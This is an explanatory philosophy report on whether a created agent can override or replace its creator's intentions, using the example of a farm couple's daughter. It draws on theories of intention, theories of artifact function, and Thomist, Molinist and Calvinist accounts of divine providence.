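# Whether a created agent can override or replace its creator's intentions

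## What the question asks

A *creator*, in this report, is anyone who brings an agent into existence on purpose. Philosophers who discuss creators have in mind gods, parents and engineers. A creator usually intends the new agent to do something or serve some purpose, and that is the *creator's intention*. The new agent can form its own intentions, which may conflict with the creator's. Whether the created agent can then override or replace the creator's intention depends on what intentions are and how much a creator can determine about the agent it makes.

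Suppose a couple own a farm and have nobody to leave it to. They conceive a daughter, Nora, so that she will run it after them, and they raise her to do the work. At nineteen, Nora decides to become a physician.

The question of content is whether Nora could intend something that her parents never intended for her. She plainly does intend to practise medicine, but her parents supplied her genes, her schooling and most of her early ideas, and someone who traces everything in her mind back to them will want to know in what sense the intention is hers. The question of outcome is whose intention prevails when the two conflict. If Nora formed her plan, ran out of money after a year and came home to the farm for good, she would have had an intention of her own, but her parents' intention would have prevailed.

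Another question is what Nora is for. Her parents had an answer before she existed. An *assigned purpose* is an end that someone else's intention gives to a thing or an agent, and an *adopted purpose* is an end that an agent takes up as its own. Forty years in a clinic do not show whether Nora's purpose is the assigned one or the adopted one, or whether a person is for anything at all.

The question of authority is whether her parents' plan gives Nora a reason to obey it. One can accept that they made her for farming and still deny that she owes them any farming. She might also have a good reason to take over the farm that has nothing to do with why they conceived her, such as a promise she made at sixteen. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. If Nora qualifies as a physician, that would largely settle the question of outcome, but it would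 not help answer the questions of purpose and authority.

### Intention, desire and prediction

An intention is a commitment to a course of action or to an end. It guides planning and conduct, and it is more settled than a desire. *Intention* (Anscombe 1957), where much of the modern debate starts, introduces the subject under three headings: the intention someone has for the future, the intentional action, and the further intention with which someone acts. All three apply to Nora's parents. They conceived a child intentionally, with the further intention that she run the farm, and for years afterwards they intended to hand it over to her.

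A person can rationally want two things while knowing that she cannot have both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and wanting to finish a paper today. Intending to do both, while knowing that there is time for only one, would be irrational. So Nora may want both the farm and the hospital all through her teens, and the conflict becomes a fault in her thinking only if she intends both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Bratman's view that even a predominant desire falls short of an intention, because someone can have it without being committed to act.

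Prediction is harder to separate from intention, because the same words can express either. "Nora is going to run the farm" is a prediction when a neighbour says it because farmers' children in the district usually stay. When her parents say it, they may be announcing what they have decided to bring about. Anscombe distinguishes the two by how the speaker would justify the statement, since a prediction rests on evidence and an expression of intention rests on reasons for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that this distinction needs an account of reasons for acting, which Anscombe takes up only later in the book. There she ties them to the question "Why?", in the sense that asks what a person is doing something for. A statement about the future expresses an intention when the question, in this sense, applies to it.

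Some philosophers hold that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is something odd about saying "I intend to do it, but I might not." Even on that view, the intending agent's belief has different support from the neighbour's. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, describes a teacher who knows what she is going to write on the board because she has planned it, without looking for evidence. Nora's parents' plan can give them this sort of knowledge of what they themselves will do, for instance that they will teach her to drive the tractor. But they have to estimate what she will do at nineteen from what they know of her, as the neighbour does, though with better information.

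### The shopping list

Anscombe's best-known illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length, is about a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man's list directs what he buys. If it has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he would be foolish to fix it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, which is a record of what the man buys, and the detective should correct it.

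Later writers, including Thompson (1998) in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, call this a difference in "direction of fit". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the familiar thesis that beliefs and desires are mental states with opposite directions of fit goes back to John Searle in 1975. Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it and by doing it.

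The man's wife may have written the shopping list. It is then an order rather than an expression of his own intention, but if he buys the wrong thing, the mistake is still in his performance. The plan Nora's parents made for her is like the list in that it is not a record. When Nora leaves for medical school, they cannot make the plan correct by rewriting it to read "physician", whereas the neighbour can and should revise his forecast. But the man took his wife's list and went out with it, while Nora took on no errand. So far, the mismatch shows only that her parents failed to bring about what they intended. To count it as a mistake in *her* performance, one would first have to show that their plan had the standing of an order for her, which is again the question of authority.

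### What intentions do

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons why people don't leave every decision to the last moment. They often lack time to deliberate when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their future selves. Intentions meet these needs as parts of larger plans, which start out incomplete and which the agent fills in over time.

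In Bratman's example, he plans to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening and so must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. He does not keep asking himself whether to fly on Sunday, and would reconsider only if something relevant changed.

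The example shows the three roles that Bratman gives to intentions. An agent with an intention reasons about how to carry it out, rules out options incompatible with its existing plans, and tends not to reconsider the intention, though how reluctant it should be is disputed. Intentions also normally control what the agent does when the time comes to act.

These roles let us tell whether Nora intends to become a physician or merely likes the idea. If she intends it, she is working out how to pay the fees, has turned down the lease on the neighbouring field, and does not reconsider the decision from scratch every time her father mentions the harvest. Her parents likewise showed their intention when they bought better machinery with her in mind and refused an offer for the land.

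Each of these plans may be internally consistent, even though they conflict with each other. Bratman's requirement of consistency applies to one person's intentions, taken together with that person's beliefs, which limits how far it supports the parents. Nora would be irrational if she intended both to practise full-time in a distant city and to milk the herd every morning, but not merely because her intentions conflict with her parents'. Planning is useful partly because it lets people coordinate, and a family whose members plan against each other loses that benefit. But both sides lose it, so the loss does not show that Nora is the one who should give way.

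### What an intention can be about

Intentions also differ in what they are about. Nora's father intends the barn to stay dry, which is an intention about an external object. Nora's intention to sit the entrance examination is about her own action. She may also intend to be the kind of physician who never turns away a patient who cannot pay. This intention is about what kind of agent to be. No single act would complete it, and it works indirectly, by shaping the intentions she later forms about particular patients.

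The parents' intention for Nora does not fit neatly into any one of these. They formed it before Nora existed, so in that respect it resembled a plan for a barn they had yet to build. But they wanted Nora to act, and if they hoped for a daughter who loved the land, they also wanted her to be a certain kind of agent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person can only intend *to do* something, while others treat intending *that* something be so as the basic case. On the first view, "they intend that Nora run the farm" is short for "they intend to bring it about that Nora runs the farm." If that view is right, the parents' intention was always about their own conduct, and Nora's farming was the result they wanted. This reading fits the case well, because it explains how the parents could do everything they planned and still not get what they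 intended.

### Overriding and replacing

A created agent *overrides* its creator's intention when it acts on a conflicting intention of its own while the creator's still stands. It *replaces* that intention when it adopts a different purpose, and this purpose, rather than the assigned one, becomes what the agent is for.

An agent can override its creator's intention without replacing the purpose its creator assigned. Suppose Nora qualifies and works in a city hospital while her parents still keep the farm ready for her. She has overridden their intention. Suppose also that she tells a friend that the farm is what she is for and that she has walked away from it. She is not sorry and would do it again. She has acted successfully on her own intention, but she still gives her parents' answer to the question of what she is for. If she had come to think that she is for healing people, and that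 the farm was only ever her parents' idea, she would at least have tried to replace the purpose they assigned.

The words "at least have tried" are needed because, although Nora can certainly change the answer she gives and lives by, she may not be able to make the new answer *true*. That depends on whether a person can settle their own purpose, and a defender of the parents' plan may say that they can't.

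A created agent can also replace an intention without overriding it. If Nora's parents had sold the land and dropped the plan when she was twelve, they would no longer have had an intention for her to act against. She could still have grown up thinking of herself as the girl they had for the farm, and later replaced that purpose with medicine.

### Free will

Almost every discussion of created agents uses the word "free", so it needs a fixed meaning. The philosopher Christian List offers a usable definition with three conditions in *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025). First, the bearer of free will must be an intentional agent, which means that it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Second, it must have different courses of action that it could really take. Third, it must control what it does, in the sense that its own intentional states make the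 difference to how it acts. *The naturalistic case for free will part 2* (List, 2019) treats each condition as necessary and the three together as sufficient. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not.

List rejects the stronger demands that a free agent be able to break the laws of nature and that it have controlled everything that formed its character. The second demand would mean that Nora could not be free, because she did not choose her parents, her upbringing or the reason for her existence. But nobody chooses these things, so the demand cannot distinguish Nora from a child whose parents had no plan for her.

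The condition about alternatives is the most contested of the three. In some of his writings, Daniel Dennett denied that freedom requires alternatives. He pointed to Martin Luther, who reportedly declared that he could do no other when he stood by his criticism of the Church, an act we still regard as free. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to abandon. Similarly, if Nora tells her parents that she cannot stay, the more natural reading seems to be that she could, but only by abandoning her values.

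Incompatibilists hold that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything that happens. Anscombe, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that freedom would then be "perfectly illusory". Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if everything is determined. List argues in *Free will, determinism, and chance* that an agent's choices can be open at the level where we describe agents, even if the underlying physical processes are deterministic.

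None of List's conditions concerns how an agent came to exist or what it is made of, and he applies the same test to humans and machines. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that the test picks out only functional autonomy, and cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they took the robots to be conscious. These ascriptions are weak evidence about what free will requires. Still, the objection identifies consciousness as a condition that List leaves out. That would matter for a machine that met his three conditions without being conscious, though not for Nora.

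## How a maker's intention gives an object its purpose, and how users change it

Whether or not Nora is for running the farm, its barn is clearly for keeping hay dry and its tractor for pulling machinery. They have these purposes because of what people intended when they made them. Objects are therefore the most favourable case for the view that a maker's intention settles what a thing is for. Even here, philosophers disagree about how much the maker settles and how far later users can change an object's purpose.

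### From an intention to a purpose

Philosophers usually define an artifact as an object that someone made intentionally for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks this definition into three conditions. The maker must produce the object intentionally, which rules out shavings from carving wood. The maker must modify some material, which rules out a stick thrown for a dog. And the maker must have a purpose for the object, which rules out scraps from tearing up paper for no reason.

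The stick still has a purpose while the game lasts, so an object can have a purpose without having a maker. Randall Dipert calls such an object an instrument, such as a stone that someone hammers with. If someone shapes the stone for hammering, it becomes a tool. Dipert reserves "artifact" for tools whose makers also intend people to recognise them as tools, such as a claw hammer of the standard shape.

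In the simplest case, an object gets its purpose when someone picks it out or shapes it, believes that it can produce a certain effect, and intends people to use it for that effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander thinks that nothing more is necessary. A woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel a function, whereas a bird's wing needed a long history of natural selection before it was for flying. A designer also gives a new hammer its function immediately, and only has to believe or hope that it will work.

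A maker's intention usually affects an object more than a user's does, because it includes a description of the object. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the object's existence and some of its properties depend on this description. A carpenter who intends to make a milking stool has a low, steady seat in mind, and that is partly why the stool comes out low and steady. Someone may intend to use a tree stump as a seat, but that intention did not shape the stump.

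The philosopher Peter Kroes distinguishes giving an object a function from believing it has one. If Nora finds an unfamiliar tool in the barn and concludes it is for driving screws, she has *ascribed* a function to it. She may be wrong, because her conclusion, like the detective's list in Anscombe's story, has to match something that is already so. If she uses the tool to drive screws, she has, at least implicitly, *assigned* it that function.

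Some functions depend on the intentions of many people. John Searle's example is money, which can be gold or bitcoin and works as money only because people collectively accept it. One person can decide to use a banknote as a bookmark, but that decision does not stop it from being money.

### Accounts based on the maker's intention

In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki describes a family of accounts on which an artifact is what its original author (its designer, inventor or builder) intended it to be. Dipert's and Lynne Rudder Baker's accounts are of this general type.

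Amie Thomasson argues that a thing is a screwdriver only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. The maker must have a substantive idea of what screwdrivers are, which must largely match that of earlier makers, if there were any. The maker must also try to give the object the features that fit this idea. A metalworker who had never heard of screws and accidentally produced a rod of the right shape would therefore not have made a screwdriver.

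Thomasson's conditions concern what kind of thing an object is, and she denies that function alone determines this. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people normally rinse a sponge and throw a paper towel away, and this difference is part of what makes them different kinds of thing. So on her account, the maker has more control over what kind of thing an object is than over everything it is for.

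It can also be hard to say who the maker is. According to *Doing Things with Things*, design and production are typically collaborative, and designers may take advice from the people who will make or use the object. Anyone who bases an object's function on its maker's intention therefore has to explain how a group can have an intention.

### An account based on plans for use

In *Produced to Use* (2009), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas describe artifacts as objects embedded in use plans, and argue that function cannot be the central concept in an account of artifacts. A use plan is a series of actions that someone has thought out to reach a goal, and at least one of those actions involves handling the object. The plan for a kettle is roughly to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour.

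On their theory, a function is always relative to a plan of this kind. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, sets out three conditions that must hold before a person can justifiably ascribe a function to an object:

- The person believes that the object has the relevant capacity when someone uses it according to the plan, and that this capacity is part of the reason why the plan works.
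- The person can justify both beliefs. An engineer may have a scientific explanation, while an ordinary user may only have read the packaging.
- The people who developed the plan deliberately selected the object for that capacity and communicated the plan to others.

Designers normally develop the original plan, but users are free to invent plans of their own, and some of these become standard.

### Accounts based on a history of copying

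Ruth Millikan's account gives history a larger role. An object's *direct proper function* is the effect for which people reproduced earlier objects of its kind. A kitchen knife is for cutting because earlier knives cut, and people kept making them for that reason.

This leaves out inventions, which have no earlier objects of their kind. Millikan accounts for them with *derived proper functions*, which she illustrates with a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has turned before. The mechanism that produced the shade evolved to match the animal's skin to its surroundings, so the new shade is for camouflage. Millikan thinks that human intentions also have an evolved function, which is to produce things that accomplish what the person intends. If someone sets out to make an entirely new type of can opener, the result is therefore for opening cans, even if it can't open any.

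Beth Preston accepts Millikan's direct proper functions but not the derived ones. She adds *system functions*, which depend on what an object actually does as part of a larger arrangement. The proper function of a plate is to hold food, but a plate can also catch water under a plant pot or press the moisture out of tofu. People intend these uses, but Preston doesn't treat their intentions as the source of the function, because the intentions have a history too. Nobody could intend to use a plate as a saucer for a pot plant in a culture without plates and pot plants.

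### The screwdriver, the tablet and the gate

Suppose Nora's father once uses a screwdriver to open a tin of paint. On Neander's view, he gives the screwdriver a new function when he chooses it for prising off the lid. Users can then add purposes very easily, which makes it hard to explain why the screwdriver is still *really* for driving screws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general difficulty for accounts based on intention, since the manufacturer and Nora's father both intended to get an effect from the tool. Thomasson can at least reply that it remains a screwdriver because of what its maker intended.

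Houkes and Vermaas's conditions give a different result. Nora's father has a plan and good grounds for thinking it will work, but unless he tells somebody about it, he has only used the screwdriver, not given it a function. If he shows Nora the trick, he seems to meet the communication condition, but it would still be odd to say that the screwdriver is now for opening paint. Preston's account fits this case best, because it treats opening the tin as a system function and leaves the screwdriver's proper function unchanged.

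For the second case, suppose a company develops a tablet to lower blood pressure, and physicians later find that it also prevents migraine. If only the original maker's intention counts, the tablet is still only for lowering blood pressure, however many people take it for migraine, which is hard to believe. Houkes and Vermaas can easily explain the new function. The physicians select the tablet for its effect on migraine, use trials to justify their belief that it works, and pass on a plan with its own dose and timing. The tablet now has two functions, each relative to a plan.

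It is less clear that their theory lets users *replace* a function. If physicians switched from the tablet to a better drug for blood pressure, the old plan would no longer be standard, but it would still be in the textbooks, and one could still justifiably ascribe the old function to the tablet relative to it.

On Millikan's and Preston's accounts, the physicians' discovery does not change the tablet's direct proper function, because nobody had yet made such tablets to prevent migraine. But if the company keeps making them only because they prevent migraine, later tablets will have a new proper function in place of the old one. Millikan could allow this sooner than Preston, since the first batch made for migraine would have a derived function. On either account, Nora cannot change the direct proper function of the tablet in her hand, though users can change what a line of products is for.

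The third case is a gate that Nora's uncle built to open when the cows reach it and close behind them. It is the first of its kind, and it has never opened. Neander would count it as a gate for letting cows through, because that is what the uncle hoped it would do. Millikan would agree, because it has a derived function. Thomasson requires the maker's intention to be largely successful, so she may have to say that the uncle has not made an automatic gate.

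Preston would have to deny that the gate is for letting cows through, since it has neither a history nor the right effect, though it might have the system function of a fence. This is tolerable for a failed invention but harder to accept for fertility talismans, which seem to be for fertility and which people have kept making for that purpose, even though they don't work.

On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the answer depends on the uncle's grounds for believing that the gate would open. If he tested the mechanism and his calculations were sound, he was justified. Once he learns that the gate doesn't open, he no longer has that belief, so De Ridder amends the theory to let him believe instead that it *should* have the capacity to open. Someone who tried to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks could not justify either belief. The amended theory seems the most sensible treatment of failed devices,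 because a device can have a function without working, but not just because its maker hoped it would work.

### Whether the inventor has the final say

Dennett (1990) argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* that an inventor is "just another user". Inventors usually know more than others about what their devices can do, but they do not have the final say on what the devices are for.

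He begins with texts, and argues that the author's intention does not always settle which interpretation is correct. Authors can forget what they meant, or insist on a poor interpretation of their own work. Finding the intention written in the author's brain would not always help either, because it would be another text that someone would have to interpret. We come to think that intention makes an interpretation correct because asking the author works so well in cases like an unclear instruction manual.

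The same goes for devices. A person who sets out to invent an alarm clock may produce something useful at best as a paperweight. People buy old sad-irons (heavy irons for pressing clothes) to use as bookends, and the owner of an obsolete mainframe computer might use it to moor a boat. Dennett also applies the argument to robots. If a robot does something ambiguous, its designers' intentions are useful evidence, but the environment may have changed the design in ways they did not foresee.

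Archaeologists often can't ask an object's makers what it was for, so they consider what it would have been good at. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Researchers calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that it would have accurately represented the motions of the planets as people then understood them. Dennett concludes that it was almost certainly a planetarium. This example supports his view less than the sad-irons do, because someone who thinks that makers fix functions can treat the mechanism's accuracy as evidence of what its makers intended. We already know what the makers of the sad-irons intended, but we can't tell from that what the irons are for now.

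Although Dennett writes that users decide what an artifact is for, he ends the paper by denying that they have more authority than the author. He points out that what is useful can change quickly and that there need not be one determinate answer to what a thing is for. These claims are hard to reconcile unless he means that how people use a thing matters but no user can settle its function by announcing it, so the man with the mainframe can make it an anchor but not a lifeboat.

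The psychologist Paul Bloom, however, argues that even if people used every flatiron as a doorstop, we would not want to classify flatirons as doorstops. This is a good objection to letting users decide what an artifact *is*, but an iron can remain an iron when its owner gives it a new purpose, such as holding a door open. Hilary Kornblith gives users more weight even in classification, because their concept of a thing seems decisive once nobody uses it for the purpose its maker intended.

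### Malfunction

A stronger reply to Dennett is that we need the maker's intention to tell when something has gone wrong. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker, 2009) defines a malfunction as an object's failure to perform its intended function when that function is physically possible and a competent person tries to use the object under the conditions its designer intended. By this definition, a car that has run out of petrol is not malfunctioning, and neither is a perpetual-motion machine, whose intended function is impossible.

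By this definition, the uncle's gate malfunctions if it stays shut when the cows arrive, provided such a gate is physically possible. The screwdriver does not malfunction if its tip bends on the paint tin, because its maker did not intend it for use on paint tins.

De Ridder gives the example of his car, which takes him to work. Suppose its sound also regularly sends a child to sleep. If the car won't start, he can complain that it *ought* to, even if he had never driven it before, because competent engineers built it to provide transport. If the child stays awake, he can say only that the car has usually put the child to sleep before. *Knowledge of artefact functions* bases the idea of "improper" use on a similar relationship, in which designers tell users how they ought to use a thing.

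The reply shows that a designer's intention is of more than historical interest, but not that the designer's standard is permanent. De Ridder allows that users' intentions can also ground claims about what an object ought to do, once a new use has become widespread and standard. When Nora first prescribes the tablet for migraine, a patient who gets no relief has no reason to call it defective. If physicians everywhere prescribe it for migraine years later, a batch that has no effect on migraine is defective, whatever the company originally intended.

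A later intention can change the purpose that an earlier one gave an object, though one person's intention may not be enough. The tablet's chemistry limits what anyone can sensibly use it for, but the tablet has no intentions about its own use. Whether an agent can give itself a new purpose, as a user can give one to a tool, is a further question. A mainframe certainly cannot, and it has no way to refuse if its owner turns it into an anchor.

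## Whether a creator can intend what a free agent will do

Nora, unlike the mainframe, can refuse what someone else has planned for her, so it is doubtful whether her parents could ever have intended her to run the farm. They wanted it and worked towards it. But people normally intend only what they take to be theirs to decide, and what Nora does at nineteen seems to be up to her.

### Intending what is up to someone else

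Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, describes an intention as the attitude with which a person settles a question that is up to her. The intention makes things turn out one way, and she regards them as settled that way. Having a goal doesn't settle such a question. For example, an academic can have the goal of winning a fellowship, but other people decide who gets it, so she probably can't intend to win it, though she can intend to try.

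*Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (Roth 2014) uses the name "Settling Condition" for the principle that a person can intend only what she takes to be up to her to settle. This principle makes it hard to explain how one person can intend a shared action, such as two people lifting a sofa. If one of them intends that *they* lift it, she seems to have decided what the other will do. Velleman argued that she cannot regard the other person's action as both decided by her and still up to him.

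Velleman allowed an exception for people who control others. A commander whose soldiers do whatever he tells them can decide what they will do. Nora's parents had nearly this much control when she was six and they decided that she would feed the hens. They did not have it before she was born, when there was nobody to command, or when she was nineteen.

Bratman replied in *I Intend that We J*, where "J" stands for any joint activity. His solution makes each person's intention depend on the other's, and Velleman added a note to his own paper conceding that Bratman had refuted the objection. Roth discusses a related answer, which he says Bratman's view inspired, that replaces control with prediction. Suppose Nora's mother wants the hay in by Saturday and needs a neighbour's baler. She knows him well and expects that he will lend it if she asks. Her decision to ask then settles whether the hay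 gets in, even though he could refuse, so she can intend that the hay be in by Saturday.

Roth doubts that this works for joint activity. A person deciding what to do cannot fully take a predictor's view of her own conduct, and he argues that a prediction about what "we" will do may therefore undermine the decision it was supposed to make possible. The difficulty seems less serious for parents who predict what their grown daughter will choose, because the decision is not theirs. Their relationship with her also differs from the ones that interest Bratman most. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) considers only small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, such as two people singing a duet, and leaves out an orchestra with a conductor.

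Some philosophers reject the Settling Condition altogether. They would say that Nora can intend that her friends come to supper on Friday while knowing that some of them may decide not to. She is shopping for six and has turned down another invitation, which is how people behave when they intend something.

Whether Nora's parents intended that she run the farm, or only had it as a goal, therefore depends partly on what they believed. If they were confident that a child who grew up with the work would choose to stay, they could intend it even under the Settling Condition. If they only hoped she would, they could intend only to try. Roth also points out that "settling" what someone does can mean having the power to bring it about or having the authority to decide it. Nora's departure shows that her parents lacked the power, but it does not by itself show that they lacked the authority.

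### Three things a creator may intend

A creator may intend to make an agent, to give it certain capacities, and for it to perform a certain act. Nora's parents intended to have a child and intended her to be strong, patient and good at planning. If they were confident enough, they also intended her to run the farm.

The first intention cannot conflict with any of Nora's, because they had carried it out before she could intend anything. She may wish she had never been born, but she can't intend it.

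The second is similar, because Nora's parents succeeded in giving her patience and a talent for planning even though she used both to get into medical school. She could also try to lose a capacity, for instance by avoiding tractors until she has forgotten how to drive one. But this conflicts with her parents' intention only if they intended her to *keep* the skill, in which case their intention was partly about what she would go on doing.

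The third intention is that Nora perform a certain act. She can intend something incompatible with it while her parents still hold it, and she does so when she signs a contract with a hospital. Parents in this situation sometimes tell a child that they gave her everything she has. That may well be true, but it means only that they carried out the first two intentions. It doesn't affect whether she has acted against the third.

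### A creator who intends free choice

Suppose Ruth's parents intend only that she choose her own occupation. Whether she chooses dentistry or farming, she does what they intended. If she chooses an occupation they have never heard of, she intends something they never intended for her, but she does not override their intention, because the two intentions do not conflict.

It is hard for Ruth to disobey such parents. She might try by refusing to choose and taking whatever job her aunt picks for her. If letting her aunt decide is a choice, Ruth has still done what her parents intended. If it isn't, she has frustrated their intention, but only by failing to choose. One of her *choices* can be disobedient only if her parents intended something more specific, such as that she stay out of the army.

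Parents can also make their own plans conditional. Roth's example is someone who intends to go to the beach so long as it is sunny. She has committed herself as far as she can, since she doesn't control the weather. Nora's parents might have intended to hand over the farm if she chose it, and her leaving would not have conflicted with that intention. But the condition has to be outside their control. Roth imagines a person who intends to pay someone a thousand dollars so long as she doesn't snap her fingers in the next minute. She can get out of paying just by snapping her fingers, so she has hardly committed herself to anything.

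Many parents intend their daughter to choose for herself and also intend her to choose the farm. Velleman's original argument would rule out holding both intentions, since they cannot leave a decision to her if they have already made it. If predicting her choice can replace controlling it, they can hold both, provided they expect her to choose the farm freely. If she chooses medicine instead, she fulfils the first intention but frustrates the second, so reminding them that they wanted her to decide for herself answers only part of their complaint.

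### Joseph and his brothers

Theologians have long discussed a creator who made everything and who, unlike Nora's parents, cannot be wrong about what his creatures will do. One of their main examples is the story of Joseph in the Book of Genesis. Joseph's jealous brothers sell him to traders, who take him to Egypt. He rises to high office, stores grain, and years later saves many people from famine, including his brothers. When they fear his revenge, he tells them, "ye thought evil against me; but God meant it unto good" (Genesis 50:20). The Hebrew text uses the same verb for "thought" and "meant".

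Joseph's brothers sold him to be rid of him, while God intended the sale to keep people alive. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas observes in *Man's Ultimate End*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, that acts of the same physical kind can serve different ends, as when one man kills to uphold justice and another out of anger. In Joseph's story, a single event serves the ends of two agents.

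The brothers also intended to stop Joseph's dream that they would bow down to him from coming true, but they ended up bowing to him in Egypt. It is unclear from the story whether they could have spoiled God's plan by, say, letting Joseph go home. Aquinas, Molina and Calvin would each explain differently why they did not spoil it.

### Aquinas

Aquinas compares things that lack reason to an arrow, which an archer directs to a target it cannot know. In his view, God directs all such things this way, as a principal agent directs an instrument. Human beings have reason and free choice, so they know their ends and move themselves towards them.

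In *Whether the will of God is always fulfilled?*, Aquinas uses the example of a just judge to address whether free agents can depart from what God wills. The judge wills a man to live when he considers him simply as a man, but wills him to hang when he considers that the man is a murderer. Aquinas calls the first the judge's antecedent will and the second his consequent will. Similarly, God antecedently wills that everyone be saved, but consequently wills that some be damned, as justice requires.

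God's antecedent will, which doesn't take every circumstance into account, may go unfulfilled, but whatever he wills with every circumstance taken into account always happens. Aquinas says in *De veritate* that sinners do not do God's will but that it is still fulfilled in them, because they depart from it in one respect by sinning and come back under it when God justly punishes them.

Aquinas describes antecedent will as a willingness rather than an absolute will, so it is closer to a desire than to an intention in Bratman's sense. A judge who sentences a murderer to death has not failed to carry out an intention that the murderer live. Joseph's brothers likewise did something God did not want, without defeating anything he intended. God did not will their sin either. Aquinas argues in *The Will Of God* that God wills to *permit* evil, and that any good that comes of a sin is outside the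 sinner's intention, just as the martyrs' patience was outside the intention of the tyrants who persecuted them.

Aquinas allows a good person to want what God does not. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, he gives the example of a judge who rightly wants a robber executed for the common good, while the robber's wife rightly wants him to live for the good of their family. Her will is good as long as she refers her family's good to the common good, which is what God wills. She does not have to want her husband's death, even if God wills it. So on Aquinas's view, a creature can intend something different from what God intends, sometimes without fault, but it cannot stop God's consequent will from being fulfilled.

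Aquinas argues that people can act freely even though God moves every will. In *Question Twenty-Four*, on free choice, he raises the objection that anything that moves only because something else moves it is an instrument, and an instrument is not free. He replies in *Of Free-will* that a free agent must be a cause of its own movement but need not be the *first* cause. He says God moves each thing according to its nature, and moves a voluntary agent by making it act voluntarily. He adds in *The Will Of God* that God wills how things happen as well as what happens, and has prepared causes that can fail for the things he wants to happen contingently.

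If this is right, the brothers' choice was their own and also within God's control. But the reply requires that God can cause a choice in a way that guarantees it and still leaves it the person's own. No parent or engineer can do this, and anyone who thinks a guaranteed choice is never free will doubt that God can.

### Molina

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, wanted to explain how God could direct history without determining anyone's choices, so he attributed to God what he called middle knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* and Climenhaga and Rubio's *Molinism* (2021) explain the steps in God's knowledge on this theory. The steps follow a logical order and need not follow one another in time.

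1. God knows every necessary truth, including everything that is possible. He knows that the brothers could sell Joseph and that they could send him home.
2. God knows what every possible free creature would do in every situation it could be in. He knows, for instance, that if traders came past at the right moment, the brothers would freely sell Joseph. This is middle knowledge. Such truths could have been different, but it was not God who made them true.
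3. God decides which creatures to create, and in which situations.
4. From his decision and his middle knowledge, God knows everything that will actually happen.

In the Molinist account, God arranges for the traders to come past, and the brothers choose to sell Joseph without God making them do it. Modern Molinists call this weak actualization, as distinct from strong actualization, in which God causes the event himself.

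Nora's mother relied on something like middle knowledge when she expected the neighbour to lend his baler if she asked, though she was only making a good guess. If Nora's parents had real middle knowledge, they could have compared all the childhoods they were able to give her and picked one after which she would freely choose the farm, if there was one. The same limit applies to God, who cannot bring about every possible world, because some would require free creatures to choose differently from how they actually would.

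On Molina's view, the brothers can form an intention that God neither caused nor wanted. They can't change the outcome he planned, because he planned it knowing what they would do. But God can choose only among plans that fit what creatures would freely do, and in that respect Molina gives creatures more influence than Aquinas does.

Critics doubt that the truths in the second step exist. The philosopher David Lewis asked what would have been the case if the composers Verdi and Bizet had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian, but Verdi might just as well have been French, so neither answer seems true. Molinists reply that either composer's nationality could vary in this example, whereas a woman who receives a proposal of marriage can only accept it or not. That is correct, but it shows only that she would do one or the other, and Molina needs there to be a fact about which one she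 would do.

Even if there are such facts, it is puzzling how God could know them. Molina thought that God understands each possible creature so thoroughly that he knows what it would freely do. Mooney (2020) notes in *How God Knows Counterfactuals of Freedom* that even prominent defenders of middle knowledge have criticised this account, and that one of them, Alfred Freddoso, called it arguably the weakest link in the theory. Mooney offers a different model, based on William Alston's view that God knows facts by being directly acquainted with them.

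Climenhaga and Rubio raise the more damaging objection that Molina's theory leaves nobody free. They use the example of Eve, who sins when a serpent tempts her. God relies on the truth that she would sin in that situation when he decides what to create, and his decision comes before everything she does in the order of explanation. Together, the truth and the decision guarantee that she sins and that she did everything earlier that might have influenced her. So something prior to all her actions fully explains both her sin and whatever she contributed to it, and Climenhaga and Rubio hold that nobody acts freely in those circumstances.

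A Molinist can answer that the truth that Eve would sin depends on Eve, not on God. But if her actual sin made it true, the explanation would be circular, because God used that truth in deciding to put her in that situation. Climenhaga and Rubio's model of explanation does not allow circles. The Molinist therefore has to reject the model or argue that a truth about Eve can help guarantee what she does without making her unfree, even though she did nothing to make it true.

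### Calvin

John Calvin, the Protestant reformer, rejected the idea that God merely permits some of what people do, and held that God ordains all of it. In his view, God decided that Joseph's brothers would sell him, and did not first have to know what they would do if the choice were left to them.

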